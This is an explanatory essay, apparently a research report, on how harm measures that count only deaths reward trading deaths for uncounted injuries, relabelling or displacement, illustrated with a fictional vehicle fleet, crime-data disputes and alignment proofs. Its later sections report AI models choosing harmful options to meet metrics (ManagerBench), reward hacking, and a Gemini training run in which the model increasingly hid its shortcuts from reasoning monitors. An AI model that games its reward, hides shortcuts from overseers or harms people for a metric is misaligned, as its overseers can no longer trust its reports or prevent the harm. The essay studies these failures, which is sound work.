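# Designing Harm Measures That Do Not Reward Trading Deaths for Uncounted Injuries

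## The problem and the terms it needs

A harm measure is a rule that turns the harms an action causes into a score, which some system then tries to keep low. The system could be a transport ministry, a hospital, or software that plans vehicle routes. The simplest harm measure in common use is a count of deaths, which leaves out injuries such as the loss of limbs, eyesight or the ability to think clearly. So a planner told only to minimise deaths will choose whichever option kills the fewest people, regardless of what it does to everyone else. If that option leaves more people paralysed, the score still improves.

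Leaving injuries out of the score is enough to lead the planner to this outcome, even if it has no preference for injuries. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of accident risks in machine learning, makes the general point that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment may amount to indifference about the others, and an agent may then disrupt them badly for a tiny gain on its task.

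Leaving a harm out is dangerous only if an available option reduces the counted harm while increasing the uncounted one. Many safety measures don't involve this trade. Slower traffic, for example, tends to reduce both deaths and injuries. The European Commission's *Serious Injuries* (2018), a review of research on road casualties, repeats the Commission's view that work on serious injuries "does not compete with a focus on fatalities".

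Sometimes an intervention does prevent deaths but leaves more people severely disabled. *Trial of decompressive craniectomy for traumatic intracranial hypertension* (2016) reports the results of RESCUEicp, a trial in patients with brain injuries whose skull pressure stayed dangerously high after the usual treatments. Surgeons removed a large piece of skull from patients in one group (a decompressive craniectomy), while the other group continued with medical treatment. After twelve months, 30.4% of the surgical group had died, compared with 52.0% of the medical group. But 6.2% of the surgical group were in a vegetative state, compared with 1.7% of the medical group, and 31.4% had severe disabilities, compared with 17.9%. The surgical group therefore had about 22 more survivors per hundred patients, including about 18 more who were vegetative or severely disabled.

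Surgery is clearly better than medical treatment on a measure that counts only deaths. *Deciding Under Uncertainty* (Lazaridis, 2020) compares the two for patients who value the outcomes differently. Surgery is the better choice for someone who wants above all to stay alive. The two treatments are about equal for someone who wants to function independently, but medical treatment is better if that person would regard a dependent life as not worth living. Surgery is again the better choice for someone who could accept depending on others outside the home, as long as they could spend time alone inside it.

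### A fleet with four policies

Consider a company with a large fleet of automated vehicles. A central controller sets their routes, speeds and braking. It can keep the current policy or adopt one of three others, with these casualties per year:

| Policy | Deaths | Disabling injuries | Minor injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| A | 4 | 90 | 400 |
| B | 8 | 36 | 390 |
| C | 7 | 40 | 900 |

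The company is fictional, but the proportions in the first row are realistic. The European Commission gives an estimate of four permanently disabling injuries and forty minor ones for every road death. (Its estimate also has ten "serious" injuries, a category that the example leaves out.)

The other rows could also arise in practice. Perhaps A moves vehicles off fast rural roads, where crashes kill people in cars, and into towns full of cyclists. *Reducing Serious Injuries on European Roads* (2025), a European Transport Safety Council report, reports that the number of serious injuries per death is three times higher for cyclists than for car drivers. The shift could therefore bring fewer deaths and more lasting injuries. B might be a small cut in speed everywhere. C might be a habit of braking early and hard, which prevents a few fatal collisions but causes several hundred sore necks.

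Each column of the table is a *severity level*, meaning one step on an ordered scale of harm. A *disabling injury* is a non-fatal injury with severe and lasting loss of function. Each row is a *harm profile*, the list of how many people suffer harm at each level. The usual way to get from a profile to a score is to multiply each count by a *weight* and add up:

$$\text{score} = w_1 \cdot \text{deaths} + w_2 \cdot \text{disabling injuries} + w_3 \cdot \text{minor injuries}$$

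Death has a weight of 1 by convention. If a measure counts only deaths, the other two weights are 0, and the scores are 10 for the current policy, 4 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C. The controller is an *optimizer*, meaning any system or institution that searches for the action with the best score, so it adopts A. Compared with the current policy, A averts 6 deaths and adds 50 disabling injuries.

Some of those 50 might otherwise have died, as in the craniectomy trial, but that can't be true of most of them. Under the current policy, 50 people a year die or suffer a disabling injury, compared with 94 under A. So each year A kills or disables at least 44 people who would have escaped both.

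An *exchange rate* is the number of lesser harms that a measure treats as equal to one death, which is 1 divided by the weight of the lesser harm. If a disabling injury has a weight of 0.1, ten of them equal a death. Policy A adds about 8.3 disabling injuries for each death it averts (50 divided by 6), so it scores better than the current policy only if the weight is below 0.12. Someone could honestly believe that one death is worse than 8.3 disabling injuries, so the arithmetic alone doesn't show that A is worse. The deaths-only measure is flawed because the controller would still have adopted A if A had added 5,000 disabling injuries.

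The controller's behavior is an example of *harm shifting*, which means lowering the score by moving harm into a category that the measure omits or underweights. Underweighting matters too, because a weight of 0.001 allows almost as much harm shifting as a weight of 0.

Weights can also exist without anyone writing them down. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates how much language models value different quantities of various goods, then computes exchange rates, meaning how much of one good a model values as highly as a given amount of another. By its estimate, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Such rates may not be fixed properties of a model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries shifts with the context in which people deploy it, and also tests whether the exchange rates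 shift. A designer who leaves the weights to a language model instead of choosing them may still get some, and they may change.

### Why a good statistic can make a bad target

It is reasonable to count deaths because they are easy to define and most of them reach the national records. Serious injuries are harder to count. Until January 2013, EU countries had no common definition of a serious road injury, so a casualty that one country recorded as serious could be slight in another. The European Commission cites an estimate that only about 70% of serious injuries reach the national records, and the share is far lower for some crashes. According to ETSC, a Dutch study found police records for only about 12% of people seriously injured in crashes that involved no motor vehicle.

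A count of deaths can therefore serve as a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for what people actually care about, and it is fairly informative while the usual proportions hold. An analyst who knows that the fleet killed 10 people can multiply by four and get the number of disabling injuries right. Under policy A, the same analyst would see 4 deaths, infer 16 disabling injuries, and miss 74 of the 90. The ratio was reliable while nobody was choosing policies by their death counts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that even if a proxy and a target are correlated in ordinary data, the policy with the best proxy score doesn't necessarily have the best result on the target.

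This is Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for control. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’*, on the auditing of British universities.

The slogan covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four, and the fleet could run into any of them:

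- *Regressional.* Some policies have a low death count partly by luck, and an optimizer that picks the lowest count picks the luck along with the safety.
- *Extremal.* The optimizer moves into territory where the old relationship no longer holds. Policy A does this to the ratio of four disabling injuries per death.
- *Causal.* The optimizer acts on the measure by a path that bypasses the rest of the goal. A company that stationed trauma teams along its routes might cut deaths without preventing a single crash.
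- *Adversarial.* Other people, with aims of their own, respond to the measure. A contractor whose pay depends on the death count has reason to study the definitions. In Great Britain, for instance, the official definition of a serious injury includes injuries that cause death 30 or more days after the accident.

The damage depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant think the problem is especially critical for AI. It also depends on how wrong the proxy can get. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which optimisation stays useful as long as extreme errors in the proxy are rarer than extreme values of the goal. As extreme errors become more common, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will bring about catastrophe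 unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, while a suitably constrained agent can do some good with the same kind of proxy. So a deaths-only measure might work tolerably for a controller that can only adjust speed limits, but fail badly for one that can redesign the whole network.

European road statistics show how a death count can mislead even under mild pressure. In the years after 2010, road deaths in the EU fell by 18% while serious injuries in 23 member countries fell by only 1.6%, so the death count alone greatly overstated the improvement. The gap later narrowed, with ETSC reporting falls of 16% in deaths, 13% in serious injuries and 4% in slight injuries between 2013 and 2023. The EU did not announce a target for serious injuries until 2018, and Germany's plan for 2021–2030 has a target for deaths but none for serious injuries.

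The figures don't justify calling this harm shifting. They don't show that anyone accepted more injuries in exchange for fewer deaths, and changes in how injuries are recorded can alter them a lot. In Great Britain, a new way for police to classify injuries raised the estimated number of people killed or seriously injured by around 40%.

Recognising that maiming people is bad does not seem to be enough to stop a capable AI system from exploiting a gap in its harm measure. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave language models an operational goal, a success metric and two options. One option met the goal but harmed people, with harms that ranged from minor injuries to eviction. The other was safe but fell short of the goal. GPT-4o chose the safe option 44% of the time and the small open model Qwen-3-8B only 7%, even though the models' judgments of which option was harmful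 agreed with people's. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harming people in 96% of cases, but it was also reluctant to damage cheap furniture, and met its goal in only 13% of the cases where furniture was all that was at risk. All these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but they do show that a system can recognise a harm and still give it little weight when the harmful option scores better on its metric.

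### What a designer has to decide

A designer who wants a better harm measure than a death count must decide which harms to include, how to compare them, and what baseline to measure them against.

Designers often choose which harms to include based on convenience. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a 2018 system that learned how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient died, so a survivor with lasting damage earned as much as one who recovered fully. According to the review, a binary outcome is simpler and harder to misspecify than a score for organ failure, though it gives the system less to learn from. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead bases its sepsis reward on the severity of organ failure during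 treatment. This is more informative than survival alone, but it doesn't measure how disabled the patient will be a year later. Theoretical work including *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) identifies conditions under which leaving out a single attribute always leads to a bad outcome.

Even with a complete list of harms, we still need a way to compare them. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) points out that choosing between options requires not only a definition of harm but also amounts of harm, probabilities, and some way to combine harms to different people. Engineers already build such numbers into vehicle software. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) multiplies the probability of a collision by its estimated harm, and *EPSM* (2025) converts predicted chances of injury and death into one severity score. According to *Fragility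 of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), a complete list with bad weights can go as wrong as an incomplete one.

The baseline is the state of affairs with which an outcome is compared to judge whether, and how much, harm was done. It is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect the ranking in a simple weighted sum. Subtracting the current policy's casualties from every row of the table, for example, leaves the order unchanged. The baseline starts to matter when harm means making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose a vehicle swerves and a passenger ends up with a broken spine. The swerve seems to have saved the passenger if they would otherwise have died, and to have harmed them if they would otherwise have been fine, even though the outcome is the same. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) argues along these lines that algorithms with purely factual objectives, which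 score only what actually happens, cannot reason robustly about harm, and that most existing algorithms are of this kind.

No single field covers all these questions. Alignment theory studies what optimizers do with faulty objectives, but mostly in terms of abstract attributes rather than physical injuries. Trauma medicine has scales for rating injuries, and health economics has units that measure disability and early death on a common scale. Lawyers have argued over weapons that maim, and moral philosophers over whether enough lesser harms can outweigh a death. The European Commission alone lists ten instruments for classifying or scoring injury and lost health. Hospitals and researchers use them to choose where to send a crash victim, to judge how well a trauma system performs, or to estimate a patient's chance of survival. A scale that works well for these purposes may work badly for steering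 an optimizer.

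## Ways harm goes uncounted once a figure becomes a target

Policy A lowers the fleet's death count by changing who gets hurt and how badly. The company could also improve its score by interfering with its records, without changing anything that happens on the road.

Policy A is a case of *substitution*, in which the counted harm falls because people suffer a different harm instead. In *reclassification*, people suffer the same injuries as before, but someone records them under a milder label. In *displacement*, the harm happens after the count has closed, or to people the count doesn't cover.

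Suppose the company's measure now includes disabling injuries, and consider two tricks. The company could drive exactly as it does now and write down 30 of its 40 disabling injuries as minor. Or it could hand its fast rural routes to a contractor who drives them just as badly, so that 4 deaths and 15 disabling injuries a year appear in the contractor's records instead. Here are the scores with two different weights for a disabling injury. (Minor injuries have a weight of 0, to keep the sums short.)

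| | Actual deaths / disabling injuries | Recorded deaths / disabling injuries | Score at weight 0.1 | Score at weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 10 / 40 | 10 / 40 | 14 | 18 |
| Policy A | 4 / 90 | 4 / 90 | 13 | 22 |
| Relabelled injuries | 10 / 40 | 10 / 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Rural routes handed over | 10 / 40 | 6 / 25 | 8.5 | 11 |

Raising the injury weight from 0.1 to 0.2 makes policy A score worse than the current policy, but it also makes both tricks more attractive. Relabelling 30 injuries now improves the score by 6 points instead of 3, and handing over the rural routes improves it by 7 instead of 5.5. At the higher weight, both tricks also beat policies B and C, which score about 15. A weight applies only to injuries that are recorded and correctly labelled, so better weights help against substitution but not against relabelling or handing over routes.

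Evaluators can test for reclassification by having someone with no stake in the figures recode the injuries from the original case files, without seeing the labels. If the injuries are as severe as they used to be, only the labels have changed. Evaluators can test for displacement by extending the count, such as by following patients for a year instead of a month or including the contractor's crashes, and checking whether the missing harm reappears. If the cause is substitution, the recoded and extended records will still show fewer deaths, along with a real rise in some other harm that doesn't occur among similar people outside the policy.

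### The same event under a milder label

Manheim and Garrabrant describe *metric manipulation*, in which someone sets the value of a measure directly and leaves everything else as it was. Their example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't help them learn. Reclassifying harm is also metric manipulation, because it lowers the recorded figure without preventing any harm.

A dispute over crime figures in Washington, D.C., shows how hard it can be to prove. The city's police publish a daily report that highlights certain categories of crime. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer Demands All Records from Completed Internal Investigation* (2026), a staff report from December 2025 found that the former police chief had pressured commanders, and at times directed them, to manipulate the statistics. Law Officer's *Former D.C. Police Chief Allegedly Pressured Staff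 to Downgrade Crimes* gives an example from that report. One commander described an instruction to change an "assault with a dangerous weapon" to "endangerment with a firearm", which would take the incident out of the highlighted categories. (These are categories of crime, not of injury, and an armed assault may leave nobody hurt.)

The committee's Republican majority produced that account, and its Democratic staff rejected it. In *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), House Oversight Democrats argued that crime in the city really had fallen significantly since 2023, and that the investigation was meant to cover up false claims about crime rates.

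The D.C. Office of the Inspector General then reviewed the department's controls over its 2015 to 2025 data in *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026). Fields's *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* (2026) reports that the review found the controls had broken down but did not indicate fraud or intent. The department had dissolved an independent unit that reviewed crime reports in 2013, and classification errors then went uncorrected. NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* reports that the inspectors didn't examine whether the statistics were accurate, so the figures may still be wrong.

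The Metropolitan Police Department's *2026 Year-to-Date Crime Comparison* (2026) covers recorded crime in 2026 up to 24 March, after the congressional reports but before the inspector general published the review. Compared with the same period in 2025, assaults with a dangerous weapon rose 39%, from 162 to 225, while homicides fell from 31 to 11 and robberies from 338 to 243. In May, The Washington Times (2026) reported a similar split, with these assaults up 37% and killings down 36%. We'd expect this if officers had stopped downgrading assaults. But armed assaults may really have become more common, or nervous officers may have started to record doubtful cases as the more serious offence. Recoding the old files would help to settle which explanation is right, but it would be easier to check whether endangerment offences fell by about as much as assaults rose.

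An older case, about theft, provides much stronger evidence of gaming than a suspicious trend does, because it includes a written instruction and an admitted motive. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, reports from court records that a police captain emailed his officers in March 2019 asking them to reclassify minor thefts as "taking property without right". Another officer acknowledged that this was because the city's crime report doesn't track that offence. Several officers told internal investigators that downgrading was a policy.

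NOTUS describes homicide as perhaps the hardest crime to conceal. Entries in a death count are relatively difficult to fake, but the count leaves out injuries. Adding injuries fixes that omission but brings in entries that depend on somebody's judgement, which a company with a target to meet can influence.

### Harm after the deadline or outside the boundary

Death counts can be gamed too. The American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview with the economist Raymond Fisman, describes a Chinese programme that began in 2004 and gave local officials targets for accidental deaths. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, explain that exceeding a ceiling could hold back an official's promotion. They compared each province's reported deaths with its ceiling and found that many provinces finished just under it and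 few just over.

Accidents are too random for safety work alone to produce such a neat cut-off, so some officials probably manipulated the figures. We can't tell from the cut-off how they did it, but they could have hidden deaths, blamed them on natural causes, or moved them into a period or category that the ceiling didn't cover. Provinces that tied promotion most explicitly to safety also reported larger falls in deaths, which could reflect safer workplaces, more manipulation, or both.

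Surgical statistics cover a limited period and a limited group of patients. If a hospital counts deaths within 30 days of an operation, a patient who dies on day 31 counts as a survivor. A surgeon can also keep a dangerous case out of the count by declining to operate.

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on deaths after coronary bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national data on elderly Medicare patients to compare these two states with others before and after the report cards appeared. It tracked patients at risk of needing heart surgery, not just those who had it, so the data included patients whom surgeons turned away, as a test for displaced harm must. The report cards improved the matching of patients to hospitals, but they also led surgeons to select healthier patients. On balance, spending rose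 and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients.

Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) reached a more favourable view in *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling on Access to Care and Patient Outcomes in the Elderly*. They found no sign that elderly New Yorkers had lost access to surgery or that more of them were leaving the state for it. Deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients, compared with 19% nationally. Those figures cover only people who had the operation, so avoiding risky patients would also improve New York's result. The finding on access is harder to dismiss, and the two studies leave some disagreement about how much risky patients were avoided.

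If surgeons did avoid risky patients, some patients went without an operation that could have helped them. Displacing deaths from a table can therefore increase total harm as well as hide it.

### When the harm itself changes

One of the clearest cases of substitution comes from drug policy. In August 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a prescription opioid, replaced it with a version that was harder to abuse. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that opioid consumption stopped rising that month and that heroin deaths began to climb the month after. Heroin deaths grew more in places where people already had greater access to heroin and opioids. The economists estimated that each opioid death the new version prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

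A scorecard for deaths from prescription opioids would show a success here. The harm did change form, so recoding death certificates wouldn't make the heroin deaths disappear. But drug users switched to heroin for their own reasons, not because an optimizer was gaming its score. The switch also replaced one cause of death with another, rather than replacing death with disability.

Better medical care can produce figures that resemble substitution. If trauma surgeons save more people with terrible injuries, deaths fall and severe disabilities rise, even though nobody has been hurt who would otherwise have been fine. A useful check is whether the total of deaths and severe disabilities rises, as it does under policy A. It didn't rise with surgery in the craniectomy trial, where 68.0% of the surgical group had died or were vegetative or severely disabled after a year, compared with 71.6% of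 the medical group.

The check works well in a randomised trial, where the two groups started out alike. It is less reliable for national statistics, because an unrelated fall in injuries could offset the new injuries a policy causes, leaving the total flat. A new recording system can also raise or lower the total without any bad intent, as happened when British police changed how they classified injuries.

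### Penalties in AI training

Researchers who train AI models can run the same experiment with and without a penalty, which police forces and hospitals rarely allow. One common training method uses a reward model, a second model that scores responses roughly as people would. Reward models often give long answers higher scores even when the extra length doesn't improve them, so developers may subtract points for length.

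Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested a penalty on response length in a small language model. They compared two penalty strengths with no penalty and repeated each setting four times. With the stronger penalty, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens (the word fragments in which models write), as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right.

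None of this happened in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty was the cause. The likely explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models treat answers with fewer hedges as more confident. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and neither did the tendency to give in to users who push back, at least not by a statistically significant amount.

This is substitution, because the counted fault really did shrink while others grew. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an audit of a fixed set of responses can't always detect it. A genuine fix, a substitution and an overcorrection can give identical results on every possible score, even if the auditor knows the true quality of each response in the set. The audit has to include responses from the newly trained model and measure faults other than the penalised one. For the fleet, rescoring last year's crashes with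 new weights can't show whether the controller will now send vehicles into towns full of cyclists. The company has to look at casualties under the new policy, including the kinds it didn't target, and even then it can only rule out substitution among the harms it measures.

Few developers seem to check for this. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to show that a bias had gone rather than moved elsewhere. They also retested a published correction for length on five reward models. On pooled data, the correction looked nearly perfect, with the average correlation between reward and length falling from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation after the correction was negative for four of the five models, and for three of those it was stronger than before.

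In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a model that writes a counsellor's replies to patients. When they trained it on a reward model alone, its reward kept rising, but its score on an outside test of counselling peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" also rose from almost none to about 60%.

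In a second run, another AI model regularly inspected the replies and wrote penalties for new bad habits as they appeared. The "Okay" habit spread as it had before, despite penalties for other habits, until a penalty explicitly covered it. It also spread when there were no penalties, so this is stronger evidence that a fault left off the list can spread than that penalizing other faults causes it to. But the second run ended with a score of 3.80 on the outside test, which suggests that repeatedly extending the list of faults is worthwhile even if the list is never complete.

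A training run at Google produced something closer to reclassification. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, which means earning reward through a shortcut that doesn't do the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to safety for that model. The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), covers a run in which the training acted on the written reasoning itself, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Over the course of training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

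If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46, while the number openly discussed fell only from about 89 to 80. So the drop in hacking vocabulary greatly overstates even the fall in open hacking.

The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them in the first run, but not that it caused the extra hacking, which may have grown for other reasons.

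As with reclassification, the conduct continued while the record of it got cleaner. Google could see this because it examined the solutions as well as the model's account of them, much as an auditor would go back to the case files. The analogy with bodily harm has limits, though. The model stopped mentioning its shortcuts rather than giving them a milder name, which is closer to underreporting than to reclassification. A model's reasoning also helps to produce its answer, so training on the reasoning may change what the model does as well as what it discloses, whereas an injury report comes after the injury and can't alter it. And nobody was hurt, so the run provides no evidence about whether a system would choose to maim people to avoid killing them.

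### Evidence for trading deaths against injuries

None of these cases shows an institution or a machine injuring more people in order to report fewer deaths. Weapons built to disable are a separate matter, since their designers want the injuries. There is good evidence that people relabel events to improve a figure and that officials manipulate death counts. Controlled experiments also provide good evidence of substitution, but they concern the faults of language models. The claim that an optimizer would trade deaths for disabling injuries rests mostly on inference from those experiments and on the arithmetic of policy A.

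Still, the lack of institutional examples is only weakly reassuring. A police commander can change a category in a minute but has little power over how people attack each other, so relabelling is the easy way to improve the numbers. A fleet controller, by contrast, chooses routes and speeds all day and may have no access to the injury records, so if its score rewards policy A, following that policy is the easy way to improve the score.

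## What is proved about omitted and misweighted harms

So far the case against a deaths-only measure has rested on a four-row table, and different numbers could have led to a different conclusion. Researchers in AI alignment, philosophy and economics have proved more general results about the effects of optimising a faulty measure. Some concern measures that leave out a harm, and others concern measures that count every harm but weight some of them wrongly.

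### Leaving out a harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of *attributes*, which are things people want more of. We can apply their model to harm by letting each attribute be the absence of harm at one severity level. Suppose the fleet's vehicles pass 100,000 people a year. Under the current policy, 99,990 of them avoid death, 99,960 avoid a disabling injury and 99,600 avoid a minor one.

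The model has four other parts:

- *A feasible set.* Every state of the world has a cost, and only states with a cost of zero or less are possible. The cost goes up whenever any attribute goes up, so making one attribute worse always leaves room to make another better.
- *Lower bounds.* Each attribute has a worst possible value. For disabling injuries, this is the point at which nobody avoids one.
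- *True utility.* This stands for what people actually care about, and it rises with every attribute.
- *A proxy.* This rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The optimizer moves through the feasible set and pushes the proxy as high as it will go.

Their first theorem is that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every ignored attribute has its worst possible value there. Suppose a deaths-only controller has settled on a policy under which some people still avoid disabling injuries. Letting those injuries rise slightly would lower the cost. Because cost changes without jumps, the controller could then reduce expected deaths slightly and improve its score, so the original policy can't have been the best one. The same argument applies to any policy that spares someone a disabling injury, so the controller can settle only where disabling injuries are at their maximum.

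This reasoning needs a continuous range of options, which the table doesn't have. A controller that counts only deaths picks policy A, with 400 minor injuries, even though 900 are possible under policy C.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may not even be bad. The philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* that can be adapted to harms. Suppose that averting one death always causes exactly one extra disabling injury, and that a death is twice as bad as such an injury. Every such trade is then worth making, so a controller that ignores disabling injuries still makes the right choices.

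The second theorem gives a condition under which ignoring an attribute does lead somewhere bad. Write $s$ for a state, $C(s)$ for its cost and $U(s)$ for its true utility. For every number $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

has to be *compact*. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep going in any direction without leaving the set, because the state eventually becomes either impossible or worse than $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy is dangerous in a particular sense. However low a level of utility someone names, optimising the proxy will eventually take true utility down to that level or below, provided that the lower bound of an ignored attribute is low enough. For the fleet, this means that a deaths-only controller could cause a disaster of any size if there were enough people for it to disable.

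The condition tends to hold when returns diminish. Averting the first few deaths might cause few injuries, but averting each further death causes more injuries than the last, so trades that were worthwhile at first become harmful. The paper illustrates this with a content recommendation system whose proxy covers advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not content diversity or community well-being. Total utility rises for a while and then drops, and the same eventually happens with every other pair of attributes in the proxy.

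### When the final state is worse than the start

Neth has two objections to the second theorem. The first is that it doesn't show that optimising the proxy will make things worse in any actual case, because the lower bounds might not be low enough.

His example has two features, $x$ and $y$, which we can read as protection against death and protection against disabling injury. Both must be at least 0 and satisfy $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, so each extra unit of either kind of protection uses up twice as much of the limit of 20 as the one before. True utility is $x + y$, and the proxy is $x$ alone.

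The best outcome splits the budget evenly, with $x$ and $y$ both about 3.32 and a true utility of about 6.64. An optimizer that maximises only $x$ pushes $y$ down to 0 and ends with $x$ at about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if both features started at 3, but a rise from 4 if both started at 2, even though the compactness condition holds. The lower bound on $y$ prevented further damage. If $y$ could fall as far as −10, $x$ would rise only to 4.32 and true utility would end at −5.68.

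The second objection is that the compactness condition rules out any utility function that is bounded below. If true utility never falls below some number $m$, the set in the theorem contains every state whose cost is low enough. That set extends downwards without limit, so it isn't compact. Neth shows that this excludes ordinary cases by compressing the utility in his example into the range between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks any two outcomes. The optimizer still ends up in the same bad corner, but the theorem no longer applies.

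He suggests two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best feasible outcome, at least one ignored attribute is above its lower bound. Together with the first theorem, it implies that optimising the proxy won't lead to the best outcome. *Actual Balance* is stronger and requires that some ignored attribute is above its lower bound at the start, and that every feasible outcome with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the start. When it holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the optimiser had done nothing.

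For the fleet, suppose the right weights are 0.2 for a disabling injury and 0.01 for a minor one. The current policy then scores 22. A policy that disabled 110 people and caused no other harm would also score 22. So Actual Balance holds if the fleet could, at worst, disable more than 110 people a year, which is likely for any large fleet. It also requires less of the designer than the compactness condition does, because it depends only on how outcomes rank, not on how much better one is than another.

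Neth also defines two ways to measure the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is how much worse the proxy's choice is than the best available option, and *actual proxy loss* is how much worse it is than the starting point. Here they are for a deaths-only controller that chooses policy A from the table, under two views about the right weight for a disabling injury. (The right weight for a minor injury is 0.01 in both.)

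| Right weight for a disabling injury | Current | A | B | C | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 17 | 15.5 | 20 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 26 | 19.1 | 24 | 6.9 | 4 |

At a weight of 0.1, the deaths-only controller improves on the current policy but does not choose policy B, which is better. At 0.2, it does more harm than keeping the current policy would. The ideal loss is also the most a complete measure would be worth. If the right weight is 0.2, better injury records would be worth having as long as they cost less than the equivalent of 6.9 deaths a year.

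Neth's conditions concern the long run, and neither indicates how soon the harm begins. A company that reviews its controller every month might stop it long before disabling injuries reached their maximum. But Actual Balance also allows true utility to start falling on the first day.

### Counting every harm with the wrong weights

A designer might respond by listing every severity level and giving each one a weight above zero. Such a measure always scores 5,000 disabling injuries as worse than 90 if nothing else changes. It also always scores the current policy as worse than B, because B is better in every column.

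But many bad choices remain. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Winter Cross and colleagues study *tradeoff proxies*, which rise with every attribute that people care about but may trade them off at the wrong rates. Their result depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible outcomes in which no kind of harm can fall without another rising. It assumes that there are limits to how good or bad each attribute can get. For any level of true utility, some tradeoff proxy is certain to bring true utility to that level or below, under enough optimisation, if and only if some outcome on the frontier is that bad.

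The first half of the proof shows that the optimizer's final outcome must be on the frontier. Otherwise, it could improve one attribute without worsening any other, and every tradeoff proxy would reward that change. The second half constructs, for any point on the frontier, a proxy that rises with every attribute and is highest at that point. Optimizing this proxy leads to the chosen point, even if that outcome is terrible.

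Policies A, B and C are all on the fleet's frontier. A has the fewest deaths, and B has the fewest injuries of both kinds. C has fewer deaths than B and fewer disabling injuries than A. So for each of them there is a complete measure that picks it, and in this case simple weights are enough:

| Weight of a disabling injury | Weight of a minor injury | Current | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
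| 0.05 | 0.001 | 12.4 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 9.9 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 22 | 26 | 19.1 | 24 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 14.2 | 13.2 | 11.8 | 11.5 | C |

All three measures include all three harms. But if the second row has the right weights, choosing by the first row leads to the worst of the four policies, worse even than the current one. Cross and colleagues show that a complete proxy can lead to the worst outcome only if the feasible set contains an outcome that is better in some respects and worse in others than every other outcome. They regard such sets as possible but unnatural. Policy A meets this condition because it has fewer deaths and more disabling injuries than each of the alternatives.

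The proxy in their proof can be any function that rises with every attribute. A designer who uses only a weighted sum rules out some bad choices. Suppose the fleet had a fifth policy, D, with 7 deaths, 80 disabling injuries and 395 minor ones. D is on the frontier, since none of the other policies beats it in every column. But if the fleet ran A for a quarter of the year and B for the rest, it would have 7 deaths, 49.5 disabling injuries and 392.5 minor ones. This mixture scores better than D for any positive weights, so either A or B must also score better than D. No weighted sum could therefore pick D, though a more complicated measure could.

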